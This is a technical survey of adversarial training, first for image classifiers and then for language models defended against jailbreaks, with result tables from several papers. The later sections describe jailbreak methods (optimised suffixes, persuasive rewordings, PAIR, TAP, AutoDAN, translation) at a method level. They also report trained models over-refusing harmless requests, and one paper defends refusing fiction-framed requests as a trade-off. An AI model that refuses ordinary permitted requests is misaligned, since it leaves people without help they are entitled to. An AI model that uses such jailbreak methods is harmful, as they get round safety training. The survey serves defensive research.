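A small dataset also makes the full attack practical. At the speed of Pan and Yao's PGD runs, 200 epochs on 500 CIFAR-sized images would take about two and a half minutes. Images of 224 by 224 pixels have 49 times as many pixels, so they would take about two hours if training time grows in proportion. Someone with so few images can usually run ten-step PGD several times, and has little reason to risk a collapse with a single-step method. Single-step methods become worthwhile when the project adds hundreds of thousands of unlabelled or generated images,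 or fine-tunes a very large network.

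## Why do the gains often fail against new attacks?

Each robust accuracy reported so far was measured under one threat model, with one method of searching it. A network can do much worse against a new attack if that attack searches the same set of alterations better, uses the same kind of alteration with a larger budget, or changes images in a way that training never covered, such as bending the picture instead of changing its brightness.

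When an attack succeeds by searching more thoroughly within the same perturbation limits, it shows that earlier tests overestimated the network's robustness, so the evaluation needs a stronger test. Attacks that use larger perturbations or a new kind of alteration can defeat a network even if its robustness was measured accurately, because it wasn't trained to resist those changes. Resisting them requires different training.

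### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients don't lead attacks such as PGD to damaging alterations, so the attacks fail even though those alterations exist. The network then appears more robust than it is. Catastrophic overfitting is one cause of this false robustness. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) found another cause in MNIST networks trained on strong multi-step attacks.

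They trained the same small network in several ways, with budgets of 0.3 for $\ell_\infty$ attacks and 2 for $\ell_2$ attacks. They then tested each version on 1,000 images with $\ell_2$ PGD and with the Boundary Attack, which uses the network's answers but not its gradients.

| Attacks used in training | Accuracy, ℓ2 PGD | Accuracy, Boundary Attack | Accuracy, worst of all ℓ2 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
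| none (standard) | 11.0% | 31.0% | 8.5% |
| ℓ2 | 74.7% | 81.7% | 71.8% |
| ℓ∞ | 78.1% | 14.0% | 11.3% |
| ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 | 75.7% | 59.7% | 56.0% |

PGD should do more damage than the Boundary Attack because it has more information, and it does in the first two rows. In the other two rows, the Boundary Attack does more damage, which is a clear sign of gradient masking. The network trained on $\ell_\infty$ attacks looks more robust to $\ell_2$ PGD than the network trained on $\ell_2$ attacks, but it has almost no $\ell_2$ robustness.

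The cause is in the network's first layer, which had learned filters that output zero until a pixel's brightness passes 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are black, with brightness 0. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker can raise them only to 0.3, which doesn't change the filters' output, so the filters are a real defence against the attack used in training. An $\ell_2$ attacker with a budget of 2 can pass the threshold by turning four black pixels white. But the filters' slope is zero between 0 and 0.3, so PGD has no gradient to use in choosing those four pixels.

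When Tramèr and Boneh trained on all three kinds of attack at once, the network learned the same filters. These filters hide the gradients that PGD needs for $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks, so they lower the training loss without making the network robust. The network classified 97.2% of clean test images correctly, but only 52.4% were still classified correctly under every attack. Training on a kind of attack therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to it, even if the attack takes many steps.

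In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) give a more recent example, a network that takes the expected budget as an extra input and adjusts its internal features to match. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a ResNet-18 of this type had 45.2% accuracy under PGD, compared with 43.1% for ordinary adversarial training, but under AutoAttack it had 25.3%, compared with 31.3%. Hou and Liu write that their network matches or beats the best alternative under every attack, but their AutoAttack results contradict this at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

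### Larger budgets

In the same paper, Hou and Liu used ordinary adversarial training to train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at each of five budgets, then tested each model at all five. These are the accuracies under AutoAttack.

| Training budget | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 95.1% | 27.8% | 2.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 1/255 | 93.1% | 83.7% | 71.3% | 41.1% | 7.1% |
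| 2/255 | 91.1% | 82.9% | 75.0% | 51.7% | 18.0% |
| 4/255 | 88.5% | 80.6% | 74.2% | 56.1% | 26.8% |
| 8/255 | 84.1% | 74.3% | 68.1% | 57.0% | 31.3% |

Robustness carries over well to smaller budgets. Every perturbation allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so a network's accuracy under attack can't be lower at 4/255 than at 8/255. The network trained at 8/255 was slightly more accurate against 4/255 attacks than the one trained at 4/255, though it lost 4.4 points of clean accuracy.

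Adversarial training gives little robustness to attacks with much larger budgets than those used in training. A model trained at 1/255 had only 7.1% accuracy at 8/255. The decline is gradual, however, and training at half the test budget lowered robust accuracy by only 4.5 points. The absolute figures are less reliable than the comparison, since other groups report 44% to 47% under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 trained and tested at 8/255.

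A defender who doesn't know the attacker's budget can draw a random one for each training batch. In Hou and Liu's tests, this gave 87.6% clean accuracy and 39.2% under PGD at 8/255, compared with 84.1% and 43.1% for training at 8/255 alone. Their own network needs the attacker's budget as an input. If that input is set to zero and the attacker uses 8/255, PGD lowers the network's accuracy to 11.7%.

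### Why one kind of training leaves another attack uncovered

If a new attack makes a different kind of change from the one used in training, neither set of allowed changes necessarily contains the other. In $d$ dimensions, the corners of an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$ are an $\ell_2$ distance of $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$ from its centre. An $\ell_2$ ball large enough to contain those corners also allows a change of $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$ to a single pixel, far more than the $\varepsilon$ allowed by the $\ell_\infty$ ball. On CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon = 8/255$, such an $\ell_2$ ball would let an attacker turn one pixel from black to white.

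Suppose an image of class $+1$ has one bright pixel of value 3 and 100 faint pixels of value 0.8, and an image of class $-1$ has the negatives of these values. One attacker can change every pixel by up to 1, and another can make any change with an $\ell_2$ norm of up to 4. Changing every pixel by 1 moves the image an $\ell_2$ distance of about 10, which exceeds the second attacker's budget. But the second attacker can change the bright pixel by 4, which the first can't.

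A linear classifier labels a class $+1$ image correctly when the image's score is positive. The $\ell_\infty$ attack lowers the score by the sum of the absolute weights, and the $\ell_2$ attack lowers it by 4 times the length of the weight vector.

| Classifier | Weight, bright pixel | Weight, each faint pixel | Clean score | After ℓ∞ attack | After ℓ2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| from ℓ∞ training | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
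| from ℓ2 training | 3 | 0.8 | 73 | −10 | 39 |
| a compromise | 15 | 1 | 125 | 10 | 53 |

Training against the $\ell_\infty$ attack makes the classifier ignore the faint pixels, because the attacker can reverse each of them. The classifier then depends on one pixel, which the $\ell_2$ attacker can reverse. Training against the $\ell_2$ attack keeps the classifier using the faint pixels, because that attacker can't reverse many of them at once. Each classifier is fully robust to the attack it was trained on but fails against the other.

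The compromise resists both attacks, so training on both would help here. Training on a single $\ell_2$ ball that covers both would not help, because the ball would need a radius of about 10. The image is only 8.5 from an image of all zeros, so an attacker with that radius could erase the image.

### When robustness to one attack rules out the other

On some tasks, no model can be reasonably robust to both $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ attacks. Tramèr and Boneh prove this for the artificial task from Tsipras and colleagues, which has one strong feature that is usually right and many weak features that are accurate only when averaged. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker can reverse all the weak features but not the strong one, while an $\ell_1$ attacker with a budget of 2 can reverse the strong feature but hardly affects the weak ones.

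Suppose the strong feature of an input points to class $+1$ and the weak ones to class $-1$. It could be an image of class $+1$ after an $\ell_\infty$ attack or an image of class $-1$ after an $\ell_1$ attack. The two cases have exactly the same distribution, so whatever the classifier answers is right for one and wrong for the other. It follows that

$$\text{accuracy under } \ell_\infty \text{ attack} + \text{accuracy under } \ell_1 \text{ attack} \;\le\; 100\%$$

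A classifier with 95% robust accuracy against one attack therefore has at most 5% against the other. Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar, slightly weaker result for $\ell_\infty$ attacks and small rotations or shifts, which can move the strong feature away from the position the classifier relies on.

As in the original task, these attacks reverse most of the evidence for the true class, so the theorem shows only that such conflicts are possible. Experiments are needed to find out whether photographs have them and how strong they are.

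On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh trained a wide ResNet against $\ell_\infty$ attacks of 4/255, against $\ell_1$ attacks of 2000/255, and against both. To train against both, they either used the more damaging attack on each image ("worst") or averaged the losses from the two attacks ("average").

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
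| ℓ1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| average | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| worst | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

The last column shows the share of images classified correctly under both attacks. If there were no conflict, one network could reach 66.2% there. Joint training came within about five points of this and lost almost no clean accuracy, so the conflict on these photographs is real but much milder than in the theorem. Training on $\ell_1$ attacks also gave considerable $\ell_\infty$ robustness, while training on $\ell_\infty$ attacks gave little $\ell_1$ robustness.

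Small rotations and shifts were a harder test for the $\ell_\infty$-trained network. It correctly classified only 8.7% of images under both $\ell_\infty$ attacks and rotations of up to 30 degrees with shifts of up to three pixels. Training jointly on both kinds of attack raised this to 65.7%.

### Attacks that nobody trained on

Joint training requires a list of attacks, and an attacker can use one that isn't on the list. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* measures how well a network withstands such attacks. The benchmark uses 100 ImageNet classes and includes six test attacks that differ from the usual training attacks: $\ell_1$ changes, elastic warping, changes to JPEG-compressed data, fog, snow, and a striped texture called Gabor noise.

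The score for each attack compares the network's accuracy $\text{Acc}$, at six attack sizes, with the best accuracy $\text{Acc}^*$ that adversarial training on that same attack achieves:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{Acc}(\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{Acc}^*(\varepsilon_k)}$$

A score near 100 means the network does about as well as one trained on the attack. The last column averages the scores for the six unforeseen attacks. Budgets are in brightness levels.

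| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ score | ℓ2 score | Unforeseen score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| ℓ∞, 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| ℓ∞, 8 and ℓ2, 2,400 | 76.5% | 80.0 | 87.3 | 50.8 |

Adversarial training roughly tripled the score on unforeseen attacks, meaning those not used in training. But beyond a budget of 8, more $\ell_\infty$ training raised the $\ell_\infty$ score while lowering both clean accuracy and the unforeseen score, so someone who tested only with $\ell_\infty$ attacks would have seen an improvement.

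Training on $\ell_2$ attacks worked better, partly because of geometry. These images have about 150,000 pixel values, so an $\ell_2$ budget of 2,400 covers every $\ell_\infty$ change of up to six levels. It also covers concentrated changes, such as moving 80 values across their full range, which an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8 does not allow. Adding $\ell_\infty$ attacks to this training doubled the compute but raised the unforeseen score by only 0.1, probably because training on $\ell_2$ attacks already provided most of their benefit.

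Training against $\ell_2$ attacks helped against snow, warping and Gabor noise, even though these look nothing like small $\ell_2$ changes, probably because it made the network less sensitive to its input in general. Fog was the exception, with no substantial gain.

### New shapes and new colours

Whether an attack counts as new depends on what the network learned to ignore. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ImageNet-trained ResNet50s for three epochs. In half of the training images, a semi-transparent grid of coloured polygons covered part of the picture. One network was trained on triangles in a single colour scheme, another on triangles in two schemes, and a third on random shapes in both schemes.

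The attack success rate here is the share of correctly classified images that the network misclassifies once they are masked. Masks with 5-sided and 20-sided polygons had success rates of 38.7% and 46.8% against the original network. The rates stayed below 16% for all three fine-tuned networks, including the two trained only on triangles. The fine-tuned networks were also robust to rotated masks, denser grids and stronger colours.

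Changing the colour scheme weakened the defence more. Attacks succeeded more often against the network trained on one scheme when they used either of the other two, and all three networks got worse on the scheme that none had seen. Training on two schemes reduced the harm. On masks where every property was new, the network trained on random shapes did better than the others by 18 points.

The networks seem to have learned to ignore the colours of the training masks more than masks in general. That would explain why the defence still works when the masks change shape but keep those colours, though Zimmerli and colleagues didn't test this directly.

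Clean accuracy fell from 80.0% to between 75% and 77%. Six people, choosing among ten classes, still correctly classified 93.3% of images under the strongest version of a hexagonal mask. The original network got 26.2% right, and the network trained on triangles in a single colour scheme got 87.2%.

This experiment is closer to data augmentation than to adversarial training as defined here, because the masks didn't adapt to the network. An attacker who searched for the worst mask could probably do more damage.

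### Training on more attacks, and mixing them

The most direct response is to train on several known attacks. If each attack needs one PGD search per image, the computation for the attacks grows in proportion to their number. The evaluation section of Tramèr and Boneh's 2019 paper lists 20 restarts for gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST, although *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* says they don't mention random restarts and warns that their results could fall under them.

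An attacker can also combine two familiar attacks, using part of each budget. Against a linear classifier, mixing two norm-bounded attacks does no more damage than the stronger one alone, because a mixture using a share $\beta$ of one budget and $1-\beta$ of the other does the weighted average of their damage. Tramèr and Boneh found nearly the same for their jointly trained CIFAR-10 network, where mixing $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ changes lowered accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%.

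Rotations don't simply add to pixel changes, and mixing them with $\ell_\infty$ changes was more effective against networks that had trained on each attack separately. The mixed attack lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST.

### Perceptual distances

A broader threat model could avoid the need for a list. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, try to cover every change that a person wouldn't notice. No formula measures this exactly, so they use LPIPS, a distance computed with a neural network. It runs both images through the network, collects and normalises the internal activations $\phi$ from several layers, and measures how far apart they are:

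$$d(x, x') = \|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_2$$

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) searches for the worst alteration within a limit on this distance and trains the model on it. In an online study, the distance agreed well with how noticeable participants found seven kinds of attack.

The test used 100 ImageNet classes and five attacks: $\ell_\infty$ changes, $\ell_2$ changes, spatial warping, recolouring and JPEG changes. The classifier withstood all five attacks on 0.5% of images after $\ell_\infty$ training, 12.3% after $\ell_2$ training and 32.5% after PAT, which used none of the five in training. This is strong evidence that the choice of distance matters. But the PAT classifier still failed on about two thirds of the images, and the strongest perceptual attack that Laidlaw and colleagues developed reduced the accuracy of even the most robust classifier they studied to 2.4%.

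The approach also depends on how well the distance matches human vision. *R-LPIPS* (2023) replaced LPIPS with a version that is harder to fool. On CIFAR-10, a PAT network was fairly robust to attacks limited by LPIPS but highly vulnerable to attacks limited by the new distance. Part of this drop in robustness could arise because the same numerical limit may allow more visible changes under the new distance. The threat model also doesn't cover attacks that people notice, such as a patch stuck on an object.

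In *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation*, Lin, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) leave the classifier unchanged and clean each input before classifying it. They shrink the image, which averages out much of the adversarial alteration, then rebuild it in stages. They report average robust accuracy 26.45% higher than adversarial training across different norms. They also argue that the method is harder to attack because it has no fixed parameters. This also makes the method harder to test reliably, because an attack that can't account for the cleaning step may miss alterations that would survive it.

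### Penalties, and adding attacks as they appear

A defender may learn of new attacks only after deploying a network. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, study this case. They start with one attack and fine-tune the network for ten epochs each time another appears. To keep it from forgetting old attacks, they add a penalty on how far the attack moves the network's output scores $h$:

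$$\lambda \max_{x'}\,\|h(x') - h(x)\|_2$$

The training penalty limits how far a known attack can move the network's scores. It resembles the TRADES penalty but uses scores instead of probabilities. The difference between a network's losses under two attacks is provably at most a constant times the sum of how far each attack can move the scores, plus a sampling term. If neither attack moves the scores much, both losses stay close to the clean loss. The bound doesn't guarantee that robustness transfers to an unseen attack, because it depends on how far that attack can move the scores, and training limits this movement only for the known attack.

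The table shows results for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 at three stages of training. StAdv warps the image by shifting pixels slightly, and ReColor changes its colours. An asterisk marks attacks the network had not yet trained on.

| Training so far | Penalty | Clean | ℓ2 | StAdv | ℓ∞ | ReColor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | no | 91.2% | 69.7% | 2.1%* | 28.4%* | 44.9%* |
| ℓ2 | yes | 89.4% | 69.8% | 48.2%* | 34.0%* | 65.5%* |
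| ℓ2, then StAdv | no | 80.9% | 45.5% | 54.5% | 6.1%* | 42.0%* |
| ℓ2, then StAdv | yes | 87.2% | 62.2% | 61.5% | 21.4%* | 70.9%* |
| ℓ2, StAdv, then ℓ∞ | no | 88.0% | 70.5% | 11.2% | 41.6% | 63.5%* |
| ℓ2, StAdv, then ℓ∞ | yes | 88.7% | 69.2% | 47.3% | 42.1% | 68.6%* |

Each fine-tuning stage here used only the newest attack. Without the penalty, fine-tuning on StAdv lowered accuracy against $\ell_2$ attacks by 24 points, and fine-tuning on $\ell_\infty$ attacks then removed most of the StAdv robustness. The penalty reduced this forgetting and improved accuracy on unseen attacks, but it lowered clean accuracy by about two points in the first stage and doubled the initial training time.

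Dai and colleagues' largest gain, from 2.1% to 48.2% under StAdv, is less well supported than their results on $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks. They used AutoAttack for the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ tests but only a 20-step search for StAdv and ReColor. A penalty that flattens the scores could make a short gradient search less effective, so a stronger or gradient-free search would be a useful check.

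Training on old attacks again during fine-tuning also helps. One version picks an attack for each batch, choosing those with higher recent loss more often. The results below compare it with training from scratch after all four attacks.

| Method | Clean | Average over four attacks | Survives all four | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, worst attack on each image | 84.3% | 54.2% | 37.4% | 61.1 |
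| From scratch, random attack for each batch | 86.3% | 54.3% | 30.8% | 13.2 |
| One attack added at a time, with penalty | 87.6% | 58.9% | 34.9% | 26.9 |

Continual training, which adds attacks one at a time, gave the best clean and average accuracy. Training from scratch on the worst attack was best against an attacker who can choose among all four attacks. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, it also did better than continual training. The main advantage of continual training is speed, since each update took about three hours and avoided a full retraining.

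Even random noise can improve the starting point for fine-tuning. Dai and colleagues began with $\ell_\infty$ training and penalised score changes under random noise instead of under an attack. Accuracy against StAdv rose from 6.3% to 42.3%, but accuracy against $\ell_\infty$ attacks fell from 51.0% to 40.6% and clean accuracy from 85.5% to 78.0%. During fine-tuning, the same penalty often reduced accuracy against the combined attacks.

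### Does scarce data make the failure worse?

Limited data may be part of the reason, but none of these experiments tests that directly, because the papers above all use full training sets or large pretrained models. A direct test would involve adversarially training networks on nested subsets of one dataset, attacking them with methods not used in training, and comparing each with a standard network trained on the same subset.

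Two results suggest indirectly that adversarial training does more harm with less data. Tramèr and Boneh's jointly trained CIFAR-10 networks reached 100% accuracy on their training images, but classified at most 61.1% of test images correctly under both $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ attacks. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks memorise images because they fail to find features that resist both attacks. A smaller training set would be easier to memorise. In the linear example with directed attacks and few images, adversarial training moved weight onto accidental patterns, which other attacks could then exploit.

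Studies of larger datasets suggest a modest effect at most, though they used standard networks. On the unforeseen-attack benchmark, training on about a billion images raised one network's score from 13.4 to 19.0. AugMix, which blends randomly altered copies of each image, raised a smaller network's score from 13.2 to 23.2 without extra images, and clean accuracy rose by about a point.

Zimmerli and colleagues compared 36 pretrained models under masks, colour changes, blur and other alterations that didn't adapt to the model. Attacks succeeded about 3 percentage points less often on models with ten times as much training data. But larger models tend to have more training data, and once the researchers separated the two effects, data accounted for only about half a point. The smallest training set had 1.2 million images, so these comparisons are weak evidence about the difference between 500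 images and 5,000.

When images are scarce, adding new kinds of alterations is easier than adding photographs, because an alteration that preserves the label needs no new labelling. The results with random masks and AugMix suggest that this variety helps. But Clarysse and colleagues found that masks that hide much of the object can do harm when there are few images. Testing on at least one kind of attack that was not used in training or model selection gives a rough idea of how well the network will withstand new ones.

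## Does adversarial training of language models show the same limits?

Researchers have also applied adversarial training to language models. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, but some prompts, called jailbreaks, get them to comply anyway. Adversarial training is meant to make the models refuse even when given a jailbreak.

### What changes when the input is text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can't take small steps along a gradient, as they can with pixel values, because they can only replace one token with another. Trying every combination is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about $10^{90}$ ways to fill 20 positions.

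No simple measure of distance between texts shows whether an alteration preserves meaning, either. Adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning by changing one token, while translating the sentence preserves its meaning even though every token changes. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines robustness by the output, requiring that the model not produce harmful content whatever the prompt. The threat model then includes every possible prompt, and any attack used in training covers only a small part of that set.

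The counterpart of robust error is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer. Another language model usually judges which answers are harmful, and judges disagree. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), which model looked most vulnerable depended on the judge. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, estimate that in some cases most of the successes their judge counted were false alarms. Small differences in attack success rate between papers are therefore weak evidence of a difference in robustness.

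In language models, the counterparts of clean accuracy are general ability and willingness to answer harmless requests. Tests such as MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, measure general ability. A model that refuses too many harmless requests is over-refusing. XSTest measures this with 250 harmless requests, such as how to kill a computer process, that resemble harmful ones.

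### Where the training attack acts

The main methods share a loss. Let $x$ be a harmful request, $\hat y$ a harmful answer and $y$ a refusal, and let $x_u$ and $y_u$ be a harmless request and a helpful answer. Training minimises

$$\log p(\hat y \mid x+\delta) \;-\; \log p(y \mid x+\delta) \;-\; \log p(y_u \mid x_u)$$

1. Hold the weights fixed and search for an alteration $\delta$ that makes the harmful answer more likely.
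2. Update the weights to make the harmful answer less likely and the refusal more likely under that alteration.
3. In the same update, train on harmless requests with helpful answers. Without this term, a model could do very well by refusing everything, much as a TRADES model with a very large β can do best by giving every image the same answer.

The methods differ mainly in where they apply $\delta$. R2D2, an early method, searches for actual tokens to add to the prompt. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) presents CAT, which changes embeddings, the lists of numbers into which the model first converts its tokens. CAT changes each embedding in ten gradient steps, by at most 5% to 10% of the embeddings' average size. Latent adversarial training (LAT) changes the activations, the numbers that later layers compute. Sheshadri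 and colleagues attacked four layers at once, with a separate $\ell_2$ limit for each.

Xhonneux and colleagues found that CAT protected models against attackers who can only type, even though an altered embedding usually corresponds to no real text. They also found that the same fine-tuning without an attack gave no robustness. Researchers are still studying why CAT works. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyses this question in a simplified linear transformer.

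Continuous changes take much less computation than token searches. R2D2 needs about 2,570 passes through the network to attack one example, compared with 20 for CAT. Over a whole training run, R2D2 used 299 times as many passes as CAPO, a variant of CAT that needs no harmless examples. Pass counts exaggerate the practical difference because they don't reflect how many passes a graphics card can run in parallel. Sheshadri and colleagues found that R2D2 took over 700 times as many passes as LAT, but only about 36 times as many GPU hours. *MixAT* (2025) puts the cost for a model with 7 billion parameters at $192 for R2D2, $20 for CAT and $8 for LAT. LAT took nine times as many passes as ordinary fine-tuning on refusals, close to the ratio for ten-step PGD on images.

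### Robustness to attacks outside the training set

Training a language model against one kind of jailbreak often leaves it vulnerable to another, as happens with image models. *MixAT* compares several methods on Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model. The suffix attack adds optimised tokens to the end of a request, and the persuasion attack rewords it. The fourth column counts requests for which the plain version or at least one of six attacks succeeded.

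| Training | Suffix attack succeeds | Persuasion attack succeeds | Any attack succeeds | XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 85.0% | 87.5% | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 (suffixes) | 0.0% | 65.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| persuasive rewordings | 55.0% | 2.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| CAT (embeddings) | 12.5% | 25.0% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| MixAT | 12.5% | 0.0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |

MixAT changes the embeddings of requests that a persuasion attack has already reworded. The results come from only 40 harmful requests, so each one accounts for 2.5 percentage points, but the gap between 15% and 67.5% is far larger than that. The refusals are a serious drawback, since MixAT lowered the share of XSTest requests that Llama3-8B answered from 98% to 40%.

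Hu and colleagues then tested these defences against prompts written by a diffusion language model, which can fill in a prompt to fit a given answer. The attack succeeded on 88% of requests against CAT, 94% against LAT and 77% against a version of MixAT. It succeeded on 32% against their own method, DAT, which answered as many XSTest requests as CAT. However, DAT was trained on prompts from the same diffusion model, so it had already seen this kind of attack. Against the other four attacks, DAT did about as well as CAT.

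### CHASE: training on attacks that a model discovers

In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on more varied attacks gives broader robustness. An attacker model learned by trial and error to reword harmful requests, without seeing any known jailbreak. They then trained the defender, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in two stages on the rewordings that had worked.

1. Reinforcement learning used about 800 plain harmful requests and 800 successful rewordings. Complying earned a reward of 0, and refusing earned between 0.55 and 1, depending on how well the model explained itself. This method learns from differences between several answers to the same prompt, but the defender's answers were mostly all refusals or all compliant. After this stage, it refused only 48% of the rewordings.
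2. Fine-tuning then used the defender's own best refusals as examples to imitate, together with helpful answers to harmless requests.

The test used five known attacks: PAIR and TAP, which revise a request repeatedly; AutoDAN, which evolves prompts; PAP, which uses persuasion; and translation into rarer languages. Scores run from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a convincing and specific harmful answer. Each value below is an average over two sets of 100 requests. As a control, a second defender received the same training, but on PAIR prompts.

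| Attack | Before training | Trained on PAIR | CHASE, round 1 | CHASE, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| TAP | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| AutoDAN | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| PAP | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Translation | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Mean | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.11 |

The first round of CHASE lowered the average score by 51% on the four attacks that neither defender had trained on, compared with 9% for training on PAIR. This is good evidence that the choice of training attacks matters. A control trained on a mixture of known attacks would show whether the attacker model is needed or any varied set of attacks would work as well.

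CHASE was weakest against PAIR, which adapts to the defender's refusals. On one of the two sets, the first-round defender refused only 11% of PAIR prompts, the same as before training, and its score fell only because its harmful answers were less convincing and specific. It had a 0% failure rate on PAIR prompts taken from attacks on other models, but that is weak evidence of how it would do against an attacker who can adapt to its responses.

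The defender refused none of 100 ordinary harmless requests, but it answered only 44.4% of the requests in XSTest, and that rate depended strongly on the type of request.

| Type of harmless request | Answered |
|---|---|
| Privacy of public figures | 96% |
| Definitions | 76% |
| Historical events | 68% |
| Words with a second, harmless meaning | 44% |
| Figurative language | 24% |
| Privacy of fictional characters | 16% |
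| Safe contexts, such as games and stories | 8% |

Markasserithodi and colleagues give no XSTest score for the untrained model. An earlier model in the family, Llama3-8B, answered 98% of prompts in the *MixAT* tests but 66% in those of Hu and colleagues, so most of the refusals are probably new, but the size of the increase is uncertain. Scores on MT-Bench, which rates conversations out of 10, fell from 7.42 to 5.50. Both results are for the first round only, so the effect of the more robust third round on these scores is unknown.

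They defend the refusals of requests with a fictional setting as a targeted trade-off, because most jailbreaks found in the wild use pretence or role-play. A fictional setting resembles the fragile features in Tsipras and colleagues' task, because it is common in harmless requests but an attacker can add it to any harmful one. But their reasoning doesn't explain why the defender also refused more than half of the requests that merely contained an ambiguous word.

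### Is over-refusal the price of robustness?

Some over-refusal comes from narrow training data. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered a harmful question when asked politely. The harmful requests in its training data were mostly commands, so it had apparently learned to refuse commands. The accidental patterns in Clarysse and colleagues' linear example are similar. Ability tests can miss this problem because they often leave out chat formatting. In the *MixAT* tests, training Zephyr with R2D2 left its MMLU score almost unchanged at 56.1%, but the trained model answered only 30% of 40 simple harmless requests.

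In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) compared defences on five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Their method repeatedly finds a direction in the activations that the model uses to refuse, blocks it along with all the earlier ones, and trains the model to refuse without them. The table averages their results over the five models, and averages attack success over six jailbreaks as well. Refusal training here means standard training on harmful answers that break off into a refusal.

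| Training | Attack success | XSTest requests answered | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 28.4% | 92.4% | 6.6 |
| refusal training | 11.1% | 58.8% | 4.9 |
| CAT | 4.5% | 46.4% | 5.6 |
| LAT | 2.1% | 61.2% | 5.9 |
| fail-closed | 1.6% | 79.6% | 6.3 |

LAT was more robust than refusal training and answered slightly more harmless requests, so over-refusal isn't specific to adversarial training. The fail-closed method scored best on every measure, but its lead over LAT in attack success was not statistically significant. It also had an advantage in the third column, because Coalson and Hong included 200 XSTest prompts in its training data and tested it on 50 others.

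### How far a few examples go

Hu and colleagues partly blame small training sets for the weakness of earlier defences, citing Schmidt and colleagues' finding that robust learning needs more data. They varied the number of generated prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviours. Going from one prompt to 16 lowered the success rate of the diffusion attack from 54% to 22%, while the share of XSTest requests answered stayed near 40%. Prompt quality also mattered. When the 16 prompts for each behaviour rarely worked as attacks, the success rate was 61%, worse than with one effective prompt.

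A defender can also wait for new jailbreaks to appear and respond quickly. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) assumed the defender has seen one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies. A language model writes up to 1,000 variants of each example, and the defender uses these variants and harmless prompts to train a separate classifier that screens incoming prompts. This cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on new prompts using the same strategies, and by a factor of more than 15 on modified versions of those strategies.

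Most of the benefit came from the variants, which cut the attack success rate across both tests from 12% to about 1.3%. As with generated images, the extra information comes from a model already trained on far more data. Refusals of ordinary harmless prompts rose only slightly, but the classifier had trained on prompts from the same collection, and the harmless prompts didn't include borderline requests like those in XSTest.

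Unlike adversarial training, rapid response leaves the language model unchanged and doesn't search for new attacks on the updated classifier. The modified strategies were variants of known ones, so the test doesn't measure protection against an entirely new kind of attack. Peng and colleagues note that responding after an attack is a poor defence when a single harmful answer can do great damage.

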